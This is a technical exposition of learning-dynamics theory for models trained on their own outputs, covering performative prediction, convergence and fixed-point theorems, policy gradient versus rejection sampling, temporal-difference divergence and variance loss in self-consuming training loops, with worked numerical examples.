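# Learning-Dynamics Theory for Models Trained on Their Own Outputs

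## Why training on a model's own outputs breaks the usual theory

Learning-dynamics theory describes which way a model's parameters move during training, how fast they move, and where they settle. Most of it concerns supervised learning, in which a model trains on a fixed dataset. Large language models begin training in roughly this way, on text that people wrote. In later stages, the model often answers a set of prompts, a program or another model scores the answers, and the first model then trains on its own answers. In reinforcement learning, self-training and rejection sampling, the training data therefore change whenever the model does.

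Below, θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, and the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. On-policy data come from the current model, while off-policy data come from any other source, including older copies of the model.

### Where a fixed distribution enters the proofs

In textbook results, examples are drawn independently from a source D, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z. The aim is to minimize the expected loss L(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where E is the average over examples from D. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction* that this formulation assumes no model's predictions can alter the source.

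Take the proof that stochastic gradient descent converges. The algorithm draws an example z, computes the gradient g = ∇ℓ(z; θ) and moves to θ′ = θ − ηg, where η is a small step size. If the gradient of L changes by at most β per unit of movement in θ, then

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − η ∇L(θ)·g + ½βη²‖g‖²

The proof then averages over z. Because z is a fresh draw from D, independent of everything that shaped θ, g equals ∇L(θ) on average, and the middle term becomes −η‖∇L(θ)‖², a guaranteed decrease. Independence and the fixed distribution both do their work at this point. The last move is to add up the inequality over T steps. The loss at the end of one step is the loss at the start of the next, so the intermediate values cancel and leave

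average of ‖∇L‖² ≤ (L(θ₀) − L_min)/(ηT) + ½βηG²

where L_min is the lowest possible loss and G² bounds the average of ‖g‖². The cancellation works only if L is the same function at every step, which is what a fixed loss surface means.

When the data distribution depends on the model, each step ends with a loss on the old data and the next begins with a loss on the new data, so the gap between the two stays in the sum. With exact gradients, a step lowers the loss on the old data by about η‖∇L‖². The shift in the data can then raise the loss by up to cη‖∇L‖, where c combines how strongly the loss depends on the data with how strongly the data depend on the parameters. Once the gradient norm is smaller than c, the argument no longer rules out that the shift raises the loss by more than the step lowered it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same point about retraining, where the progress on any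 one distribution has to outweigh the shift that the update causes.

A generalization bound concerns whether a model that does well on its training sample will do well on new data. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the learner chooses among M candidate models. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent quantities strays from its mean. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's average loss on n examples lies within √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) of its expected loss. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.023.

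The bound assumes independent examples because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality. It also assumes a fixed distribution, though less visibly, because "expected loss" means the average loss over the distribution that produced the sample. If a model with parameters θ₀ generated the 10,000 examples, the bound still holds for that batch, but it applies only to expected loss on the outputs of θ₀, and the retrained model's outputs will follow a different distribution.

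### The gradient when the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) represents this dependence with a distribution map, a function D(θ) that gives the data distribution produced when a model with parameters θ is in use. In the paper's example, a bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky, and the higher interest causes more of them to default. Two goals that coincide for fixed data are now distinct. A stable point is a model that fits the data it produces at least as well as any other model would. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

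The map D(θ) depends only on the current model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment reacts to θ as if it were the first model ever deployed. D(θ) is therefore not enough to describe a training scheme that adds new outputs to old ones, because the scheme's dataset depends on the whole history of the run.

For a language model with a fixed set of prompts, D(θ) is unusually concrete. It is the model's own output distribution, perhaps after a filter, and anyone with access to the model can compute the probability p(z; θ) of a given output. The expected loss is then

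L(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz

and θ appears in it twice. The product rule gives two integrals, one with ∇ℓ and one with ∇p. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, both are averages over the model's own outputs:

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)]

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use the standard names for the two parts of the gradient, calling the left one the path-wise term and the right one the score-function term. The path-wise term is the change in loss on outputs already drawn, and the score-function term is the change that comes from making high-loss outputs more or less likely. With fixed data, p does not depend on θ, so the path-wise term is the whole gradient.

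The average of ∇log p over the model's own outputs is zero, because the probabilities sum to one for every θ. This identity will come up again.

When the distribution map is unknown, as in the bank example, the score-function term is hard to estimate. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, assume that the data follow a known family of distributions, such as a Gaussian. They estimate the distribution's parameters from each batch and infer from past deployments how those parameters respond to θ. A later method, in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026), shifts each model parameter up and down and collects new data under every shifted model, which is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. Language-model training does not need such methods because log p is available exactly. Whether to keep the term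 is a design choice, and some methods keep it while others drop it.

### Five training regimes

The regimes differ in what generates the outputs, what selects among them, and what happens to old data. A verifier here is anything that scores an output: an answer check, a test suite, a learned model, or the trained model itself.

| Regime | Who writes the outputs | Who selects | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
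| Labelled data | People, or another source outside the run | The same source, before training | The whole set stays in use |
| Unfiltered self-training | The model, usually a frozen copy | Nobody | New outputs replace the old ones or join them |
| Rejection sampling | The model, frozen for the round | A verifier, which accepts or rejects | Accepted outputs serve for many passes; iterated versions then sample again |
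| Policy gradient | The current model | A verifier, whose score weights every output | Gone after one step or a few |
| On-policy distillation | The current model, as student | Nobody; a teacher model grades every token | Usually gone after one step or a few |

The standard proofs cover training on labelled data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) uses one formula for both this case and methods in which a model produces the data. In this formula, ordinary supervised fine-tuning is the special case where every positive reward equals 1 and the sampling distribution is fixed and independent of the model.

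In unfiltered self-training, the loss on an output is −log p(z; θ), so training makes the sampled outputs more likely. The method keeps only the path-wise term of the gradient, which is zero on average by the identity above. Restoring the missing term would not help. The average of −log p over a model's own outputs is its entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and descending its full gradient leads to a model that puts all its probability on one arbitrary output. Repeating unfiltered self-training for many rounds creates a self-consuming loop, the setting in which researchers study model collapse, a loss of variety or accuracy over the generations.

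Rejection sampling uses a verifier to filter the model's outputs before training on them. In the recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the model writes perhaps 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) ranks them, and the model is then trained on the best with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) used an exact answer check and a single draw of 192 answers per prompt from the base model, the model as it stood before this stage. An iterated version ran for three rounds, sampling from the latest model in the second and third. All these variants fit the accepted outputs as if they were labelled data, so they too keep the path-wise term and drop the other.

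Policy gradient, by contrast, aims to raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[r(z)]. The reward r of a given output does not depend on θ, so the path-wise term vanishes and the gradient is just the score-function term, E[r(z) ∇log p(z; θ)]. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. In Chaudhry's GRPO runs, the model generated new samples at each of 300 steps.

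On-policy distillation sits between the two. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its next-token distribution at each token. The loss adds up the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's across the tokens. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) report in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 are among the models trained this way.

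The exact gradient of this loss would weight each token by the gap between teacher and student at that token and all later ones, because an early token affects which later positions the student reaches. The usual update includes only the gap at the token itself. If the student's first token leads to passages where its predictions differ from the teacher's, the update does not penalize that token for the later gaps. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) calls this update a semi-gradient because it treats the sampled text as fixed.

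Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, note that omitting the term biases the gradient but makes it much less noisy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that restoring the term added complexity without a measurable gain. Zucchet and Linderman also remark that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on the same approximation, but this is loose at best, since the policy gradient consists of the term they describe as ignored.

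Some programmers have dropped the term by accident. Reinforcement-learning runs often add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and a reference copy, to stop the model from drifting. Tang and Munos found open-source projects that estimate this divergence from samples and then differentiate the estimate. The simplest estimate is log p minus the reference model's log-probability. Its gradient is ∇log p, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. In their small tabular test, the divergence went up over training. A second popular estimate does restrain the model, but its average gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which leads to a different final policy when there is also a reward to maximize.

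### One prompt, three answers

A model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible answers to a prompt, and the second answer is correct. Its parameters are the three logits. We exponentiate each logit and divide by the sum of the exponentials to get the probabilities.

In unfiltered self-training, a model samples answers and learns to match their frequencies. If it gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sampled frequencies average to those same values, so its probabilities don't change on average. But individual batches vary. The third answer is missing from about 35 percent of batches of ten samples, and a model that fits such a batch fully will never give that answer again.

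Under rejection sampling only the second answer survives the filter, and full fitting gives 0, 1, 0.

For policy gradient, the expected reward is the probability of the second answer, 0.3. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 0.3 × (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), or (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03). One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10.

When the right answer is supplied from outside as a label, the step instead follows the gradient of that answer's log-probability, log 0.3. This gradient is (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), and a unit step along it changes the probabilities to about 0.32, 0.59 and 0.09.

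The labelled gradient is the policy gradient divided by 0.3, and this factor explains both how far filtering matches reinforcement learning and where the match ends. Suppose we draw N answers, set the reward r to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and take one gradient step on the correct answers. Rejected answers have zero reward, so the sum of ∇log p over the accepted answers equals the sum of r ∇log p over all N. Dividing this sum by N gives the standard sample estimate of the policy gradient, so one step on fresh, filtered samples is a policy-gradient step.

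Ordinary fine-tuning code, however, divides by the number of accepted answers, K. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, as N grows, the average over accepted answers approaches the gradient of the logarithm of the success probability, which in the example is the labelled step. This gradient is an infinite sum of the gradients of pass@k (the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct), each divided by k. A finite N captures only the first N terms. With N = 1, only the pass@1 term remains, and the step is the plain policy gradient again.

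On a single prompt, the difference only changes the step size. Across many prompts, it changes what the model learns, because dividing by K separately for each prompt multiplies the weight of a prompt with a 1 percent success rate by 100 and that of a prompt with a 50 percent success rate by 2. Pooling the accepted answers from all prompts removes this effect, and the step again points along the policy gradient, but most of the pool then comes from easy prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard for the base model, and they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers.

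The equivalence lasts for one step. After that, the model's parameters have changed, but the accepted answers still come from the old model. A correct policy gradient at the new parameters would weight each old sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, applies this ratio and limits it, which, as Lambert describes, lets a run take one to four steps per batch. Plain fine-tuning on the accepted set uses no ratio, and it ends at the old model's distribution restricted to correct answers.

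The two paths diverge when more than one answer is correct. Suppose the second and third answers are both correct. Full fitting gives the three answers probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves the 3 to 1 ratio between the correct ones. A unit policy-gradient step raises that ratio to about 3.4 to 1, because the likelier correct answer gets the larger update, and later steps raise it further.

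In plain policy gradient, learning from wrong answers as well can only help by reducing noise. Subtracting a constant from every reward gives wrong answers a negative weight, but the expected step stays the same because ∇log p averages to zero.

### What survives of the convergence proof

Policy gradient violates two of the three textbook assumptions, because its data come from a moving distribution and depend on earlier steps. The convergence argument still holds because J(θ) is a fixed function of θ and fresh samples from the current model give its gradient correctly on average, which is all that the averaging step in the proof requires. The intermediate values cancel as before, with −J in place of L. In the three-answer example, J rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The proof guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, which need not be a good policy. The guarantee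 no longer holds if a run reuses old samples without the full correction, or if the verifier changes during training.

Repeated retraining does not always have a function that decreases at every step. Izzo and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the loss is zθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data z are centred on a₁θ + a₀. Take a₁ = 1, a₀ = 0.5 and very little noise. A model at θ = 1 sees data near 1.5, and the loss on those data is lowest at θ = −1. A model at θ = −1 sees data near −0.5, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever. No function can decrease at every step, because it would have to be lower at −1 than at 1 and also lower at 1 than at −1.

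Replacing each full refit with a small gradient step stops the jumping here, but the model settles at θ = −0.5 rather than at the performative optimum of −0.25. With two or more parameters, even the small steps may not follow the gradient of any function. For example, if the loss is half the squared distance between θ and z, and the data are centred on θ rotated by 90 degrees, the update has a rotational component, which no function's gradient can have.

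When a model is retrained by rejection sampling against a fixed verifier, its overall success rate cannot fall if each round draws enough fresh samples, pools the accepted ones, and produces a new model that fits them at least as well as the previous one did. The same argument underlies expectation-maximization, a classical statistical method from which the iterated scheme ReST-EM takes its name. The guarantee depends on the fixed verifier, so a retraining loop without one does not have it.

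These distinctions matter to people who hope to assure the safety of AI systems by understanding how training shapes them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give safety as one of three reasons to want such a theory, arguing that a technology nobody can clearly describe is hard to regulate. Their basic description of a learning system includes a dataset sampled from an unknown data-generating distribution. An auditor can read a labelled dataset before training begins. When the model generates the data, most of the dataset does not yet exist at that point, and an audit of the first round's outputs gives evidence about that round but not necessarily about later ones. Policy gradient does restore a fixed function to reason about, but that function is the verifier's average score, so the verifier's mistakes carry over into any assurance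 based on it.

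## Fixed-point theorems for data that depend on the model

No single function has to fall from one round of retraining to the next, so convergence proofs track the distance between models instead of the loss. Suppose we take any two models and refit each to the data it produces. If this always shrinks the distance between them by some fixed factor, then repeated refitting brings every starting model toward the same point. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions on the loss and the data under which this happens.

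### Why retraining contracts

Perdomo and colleagues study full retraining, which they call repeated risk minimization. Each round deploys the current model θ, collects data from D(θ), and finds the parameters that minimize expected loss on those data. If G(θ) denotes the resulting parameters, a stable point is a model with G(θ) = θ.

Whether G brings models closer together depends on how much the data change with the model and how far the minimizer of the loss shifts when the data change. The sensitivity ε limits the change in the data, so that the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε‖θ − φ‖ for any two models θ and φ. The earth mover's distance is the least average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) changes when the example z moves by one unit. The strong convexity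 γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in θ, so the gradient has length at least γd at a distance d from the minimizer.

The proof looks at the average gradient at a single point, G(φ). On φ's data this gradient is zero, because G(φ) is the minimizer there. Switching to θ's data moves the distribution by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and hence the average gradient by at most βε‖θ − φ‖. On θ's data, however, the minimizer is G(θ), so strong convexity makes the gradient at G(φ) at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ long. Putting the two limits together gives

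‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most that factor. Cutting the distance a thousandfold takes five rounds with a factor of 0.25, about 24 with 0.75, and about 690 with 0.99. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that this rate is the best possible without further assumptions, since some problems meet all the conditions and converge no faster.

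### A worked example

Let the loss be θ²/2 − zθ, and let z have mean 1 + eθ and a spread that does not depend on θ. Here γ and β are both 1, so the threshold is 1, and the sensitivity is |e|. Refitting gives G(θ) = 1 + eθ, whose fixed point is 1/(1 − e).

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it produces. In this example, the risk is (½ − e)θ² − θ. When e is below ½, the risk is lowest at θ = 1/(1 − 2e), which is called the performative optimum.

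| e | Retraining from θ = 0 | Stable point | Performative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, … towards 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1, 1.75, 2.31, … towards 4 | 4 | None |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, … without end | None | None |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, … without end | −2 | None |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … forever | 0.5 | 0.33 |

At e = 0.25 retraining converges, as the theorem predicts, but to a model with a loss of −0.89, while the model at θ = 2 has a loss of −1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a gap into learning, or fitting the current data, and steering, or moving the data to where the loss is lower. The data at the stable point have mean 1.33, and moving to θ = 2 raises the loss on those data from −0.89 to −0.67. Once the new model is in use, the mean rises to 1.5 and the loss falls to −1. Retraining misses this improvement because every refit treats the data as fixed. In the two-part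 gradient, the path-wise term is zero at θ = 1.33, but the score-function term, which retraining omits, is −0.33, so gradient descent with both terms would increase θ.

At e = 0.75 the sensitivity is still below the threshold, and retraining converges to 4. The performative risk is now −θ²/4 − θ, which curves downwards and has no minimum. It is −8 at the stable point, −35 at θ = 10 and −2,600 at θ = 100. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is strongly convex and ε is below γ/β. Their example is a model that predicts a biased coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. Its stable point and optimum, μ/(1 − ε) and μ/(1 − 2ε), have the same form as those here, where μ is the part of the bias that does not depend on the model.

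"Performative Prediction" also proves that a stable point and a performative optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L bounds how much the loss changes when z moves by one unit. For e = 0.25 and θ between 0 and 2, L is 2 and the bound is 1, while the true gap is 0.67. For e = 0.75 and θ between 0 and 10, the bound is 15, which is more than the whole range of θ. The theorem is useful when feedback is weak, but ignoring the feedback does little harm in that case.

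A stable point has the practical advantage of being checkable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the check as collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does any better on those data. They liken stable points to echo chambers, because no other model does better on the data that a stable model produces. Certifying an optimum would require knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce if deployed.

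### Where the theorem stops

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Strong convexity matters more here than in ordinary training, where a merely convex loss slows convergence but does not prevent it. With the linear loss zθ from the previous section and data at z = εθ, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 for every positive ε, from any start other than 0. Because a linear loss has no curvature, even a tiny nonzero z sends the refit to the end of the interval whose sign is opposite to that of z.

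The loss must also be smooth to guarantee that retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues construct a strongly convex loss with a kink, on which retraining alternates between the parameter values 2 and −1/(2ε). The gap between them grows as the sensitivity ε falls.

If a small change in the model can make the data jump, there may be no stable point. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1 and is trained with squared loss, and the outcome is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between θ = 1 and θ = 0. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a realistic example, in which doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, so outcomes jump at the cut-off.

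If the parameters must stay in a closed and bounded set and the loss is convex and continuous, a stable point exists for any finite sensitivity. However, Farina and Perdomo report a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is clearly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm, such as computing a Nash equilibrium.

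The threshold is for the worst case, and retraining can converge on particular problems that exceed it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with 18,357 loan applicants who adjusted three of their ten features in response to the model. Retraining by single gradient steps converged at low sensitivities, although every sensitivity they tried violated the theorem's condition for gradient steps. One reason is that small steps can converge where full refits overshoot, as in the alternating example of the previous section. In the worked example at e = −1.5, gradient steps converge for any step size below 0.8. For e above 1, no step size leads to convergence, because the data move further than the model in the same direction.

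### Noisy updates, neural networks and old data

Real training uses samples instead of whole distributions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate a theorem by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues for stochastic gradient descent in which every step draws one fresh example from the current model's distribution. If ε is below γ/β and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the mean squared distance to the stable point after k steps falls in proportion to 1/k, as it does with fixed data.

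This is because the error from using the wrong distribution shrinks as training proceeds. At a distance d from the stable point, the gradient on the current data differs by at most εβd from the gradient on the stable point's data, which has length at least γd. The step therefore always points partly towards the stable point. Feedback in effect reduces the curvature from γ to γ − εβ.

Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022), in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, average the parameters over the run and show that the difference between this average and the stable point, multiplied by the square root of the number of steps, approaches a normal distribution. Its covariance is W⁻¹ΣW⁻ᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the gradient noise at the stable point. W is the sum of a static part, the ordinary curvature of the loss, and a dynamic part, which measures how the average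 gradient changes as the data respond to the model.

In the worked example the static part is 1 and the dynamic part is −e. If z has variance σ², the averaged parameter ends up with variance σ²/((1 − e)²t). This is 1.8 times the value for fixed data at e = 0.25 and 16 times at e = 0.75, so a run close to the threshold needs far more data to reach the same precision. Cutler and colleagues also prove that no other procedure does better in the long run without stronger assumptions, even one that uses momentum or tries to learn how the data respond.

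A training run can also take many steps on one batch before it samples from the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this lazy deployment, and they call sampling after every step greedy deployment. Lazy deployment needs fewer rounds of data collection but more samples in total. Greedy deployment does well when feedback is weak, and lazy deployment converges faster when feedback is strong. Among the language-model methods, policy gradient is close to greedy deployment, and iterated rejection sampling is close to lazy deployment.

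Neural networks violate a more basic assumption of the theorem, that the loss is convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by stating its conditions in terms of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, even when a deep network makes the prediction. It is also more natural to assume that people react to predictions than to weights. The resulting contraction factor is √(Cε)·M/γ, where M bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction and C bounds how much a change in the data can distort the distance between two predictors.

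The theorem requires a stricter notion of sensitivity. Mofakhami and colleagues measure sensitivity with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two probability densities and is finite only if both distributions cover the same outcomes. They show that the weaker earth mover's distance is not enough by giving an example in which retraining oscillates for any value of ε. The theorem also assumes that each refit finds the best network for its data, and that some network can produce the average of two networks' predictions. Without this last assumption, the theorem guarantees only convergence near a stable point, under a condition twice as strict.

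One experiment tested this convergence guarantee on credit data with a two-layer network. Applicants redrew their adjustable features with a probability that increased with their predicted risk. Higher values of a parameter δ made this feedback weaker. The theory guarantees convergence near a stable point for δ above 0.67, and retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9. The network had only six hidden units, so the experiment gives little evidence about large models.

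Khorsandi and colleagues study refitting that also uses data from earlier rounds. In a refined version of Mofakhami's setting, fitting to the average of the last two datasets guarantees convergence for contraction factors up to about 1.155, rather than 1. In their credit-scoring experiment, the same change cut the shift in loss after each deployment by nearly half. Longer windows reduced it further, but by progressively less. Under the original assumptions, no way of mixing past datasets can guarantee a contraction factor below half of εβ/γ.

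In the worked example, keeping old model outputs in the training data damps overcorrection. At e = −1, plain retraining alternates forever, but averaging the last two rounds gives 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.63, 0.56 and so on, which converges to 0.5. Averaging keeps the process stable for any e between −2 and 1. It does not prevent the drift when e is 1 or more, because the feedback then reinforces itself.

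Khorsandi and colleagues summarize work by Brown and colleagues on environments with memory, where the next distribution depends on both the model and the previous distribution. Under a condition similar to the sensitivity limit, retraining converges to a matched pair of a model and a distribution. Suppose that in the worked example the mean of z moves only halfway towards 1 + eθ each round. The stable point stays the same, but at e = 0.75 the distance to it is multiplied by 0.875 each round instead of 0.75, so a slow environment slows convergence just as a small step size does.

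### Strong or discontinuous feedback

Two recent lines of work drop the requirement that feedback be weak. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that part of the prediction target is independent of the model and calls this part the stable signal. In the worked example, it is the 1 in 1 + eθ. Adding a penalty of δθ²/2 to the loss changes the refit to (1 + eθ)/(1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever |e| < 1 + δ. With e = 1.5 and δ = 1, it settles at θ = 2 instead of diverging.

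However, the penalty has changed the problem, since the only stable point of the original loss is −2. Hardt claims convergence only to the direction of the signal, and 2 does have the same sign as 1. When the response is exactly linear, two updates are also enough to calculate its strength, e. At e = 0.75, the first step has length 1 and the second has length 0.75. Dividing the second length by the first gives e, from which one can calculate the stable point, 4, without further updates.

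The other approach uses a random mixture of models instead of a single one. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the data the mixture produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a learner who retrains repeatedly and then picks at random among the models from all rounds reaches a stable mixture, with no assumption about how the data respond. In the example where outcomes jump at ½, an equal mixture of θ = 0.49 and θ = 0.5 produces equal numbers of ones and zeros, and no single model beats it by more than about 0.005.

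Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments this takes to roughly d·log(1/a) for a convex loss with d parameters, where a is the allowed error in stability. They prove that this is close to the minimum when a is small. They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, the mixture (under a slightly stricter definition) can be replaced by the average of its parameters, which is itself a stable model.

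This result includes the exact boundary, where the worked example has no stable point. The two are consistent because Farina and Perdomo assume a bounded parameter set. If θ must stay between 0 and 10, the drift at e = 1 ends at 10, which counts as stable only because no allowed model fits the data better.

Neither approach carries over directly to large networks. A number of deployments that grows with d is impractical for a model with billions of parameters, and the loss must still be convex.

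### Temporal-difference learning on and off policy

Reinforcement learning has an older case of a model that trains on targets it helped produce. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of a state, which is the total future reward a policy will collect from there, with later rewards discounted. It moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With linear features, the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed properties of the state.

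A single weight w sets the estimated values of two states, w for A and 2w for B. All rewards are zero, so the right answer is w = 0. With a discount of 0.9, a move from A to B gives A a target of 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is 0.8w above its current estimate. A step size of 0.1 then raises w to 1.08w. Training on this transition alone makes w grow by 8 percent a step, and after 100 steps it is about 2,200 times its initial size.

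Now suppose that B always ends the episode. On-policy data contain one visit to B for every visit to A. At B the target is 0 and the estimate is 2w, so the update lowers w by 40 percent. One visit to each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so w shrinks towards the correct value. On average, w grows only if the data contain more than five visits to A for each visit to B, which can happen when the data come from another policy or from a store that keeps old transitions selectively.

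The contraction factor leads to the same conclusion. Fully refitting w to the targets from A alone multiplies w by 1.8. Refitting to equal numbers of visits to A and B multiplies it by 0.36, which is a contraction because the factor is below 1.

On-policy data guarantee convergence for linear features in general. Let v(s) be the part of the value estimate at state s that comes from the error in the weights, and let s′ be the state that follows s. The average update shrinks the error in the weights if E[v(s)²] − 0.9·E[v(s)v(s′)] is positive. When a policy runs for a long time, s′ has the same distribution as s. E[v(s)v(s′)] then cannot exceed E[v(s)²], so the difference is at least 0.1·E[v(s)²]. With off-policy data, s and s′ need not have the same distribution, so this bound can fail. In the example, v(s′) is always twice v(s), so the difference is (1 − 1.8)·E[v(s)²] = −0.8·E[v(s)²].

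The guarantee covers a fixed policy with linear features. It does not hold in general for neural networks, even on-policy. For language models, this matters mainly when a method trains a value network on targets that include the network's own estimates, as PPO can. This kind of divergence cannot occur in GRPO, which has no value network.

### How far the theorems fit language models

A Gaussian with variance 1 and mean θ is the simplest generative model to test the theorem on. Its training loss, −log p, equals (z − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so β and γ are both 1. If the training data are the model's own unfiltered samples, moving θ by one unit moves the whole distribution by one unit, so the sensitivity ε is also 1. The model is therefore at the boundary ε = γ/β, where the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

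Like the Gaussian, any model that refits to its own unfiltered samples gets itself back on average, as in the three-answer example, so G(θ) = θ for every θ. Refitting therefore leaves the distance between any two models unchanged, so a contraction factor below 1 is impossible. Wherever ε, β and γ exist for this kind of training, εβ/γ must be at least 1, and the contraction theorem cannot apply to unfiltered self-training with this loss, whatever the model's size or optimizer.

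Every model is then a stable point, so proving that training reaches a stable point doesn't narrow down which model it reaches. With finite samples, later rounds don't correct random errors in the parameters. If each round draws 100 samples, the Gaussian's mean takes a random step with standard deviation 0.1 per round, and after 100 rounds it has typically drifted by one standard deviation of the original data.

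In Hardt's terms, the loop has no stable signal. The data have mean θ, without the constant 1 that anchored the worked example, and a penalty on the parameters would only pull the model towards zero. The model therefore needs an anchor from outside the loop, such as real data. If a share λ of each training set comes from the model and the rest is real, the Gaussian's sensitivity falls to λ and retraining contracts towards the real mean. A verifier that does not change with the model can also anchor it.

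Deep networks also violate the curvature assumption. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. A network can therefore have several separate minima with equal loss, even with a small penalty on the weights, while a strongly convex function has only one minimum.

The assumption fails even for a model with one parameter and two possible answers. Let θ be the logit of the first answer and p its probability. On the model's own samples, the local sensitivity and the local curvature both equal p(1 − p), so the model is exactly at the threshold for every θ. But the theorem uses the highest sensitivity and the lowest curvature over the whole range of θ. For θ between −3 and 3, these are 0.25 and about 0.045, so the sensitivity is more than five times the threshold.

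The theorem does not cover the usual language-model loss, even when its conditions are applied to the model's predictions, as Mofakhami and colleagues do. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Its gradient with respect to the logits is bounded, but its curvature vanishes as the model grows confident. Treating the loss as a function of p gives it enough curvature, but the gradient, −1/p, is then unbounded. Language-model training also rarely finds the best fit to each dataset. It starts from the previous weights and stops after a limited number of steps, so the result depends on the training path as well as the data.

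Policy gradient needs a different theory. Perdomo and colleagues note that one can treat reinforcement learning as performative prediction, with the policy's own behaviour as the data. The loss on an output is then the negative of its reward, so refitting the policy cannot lower the loss on a fixed set of outputs, and every policy is again a stable point. Policy gradient instead searches for the performative optimum, which retraining misses in the worked example.

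## Exact models of repeated training on unfiltered outputs

Refitting a model to its own unfiltered outputs reproduces the same model on average, so any change over the generations comes from sampling error. For a few simple models, the effect of this error can be calculated exactly. The first model is fitted to real data and generates n samples, the second is fitted to those samples and generates n more, and so on.

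### How a fitted distribution loses its spread

If each generation fits a Gaussian by maximum likelihood to n samples from the previous model, its variance equals the variance of those samples. A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. Two picks from the n samples, made at random with replacement, are the same sample with probability 1/n, and then their difference is zero. Otherwise they are independent draws from the previous model, whose variance is v. The expected new variance is therefore (1 − 1/n)v. With n = 100, the variance falls by 1 percent per generation on average, and about 37 percent of it is left on average after 100 generations.

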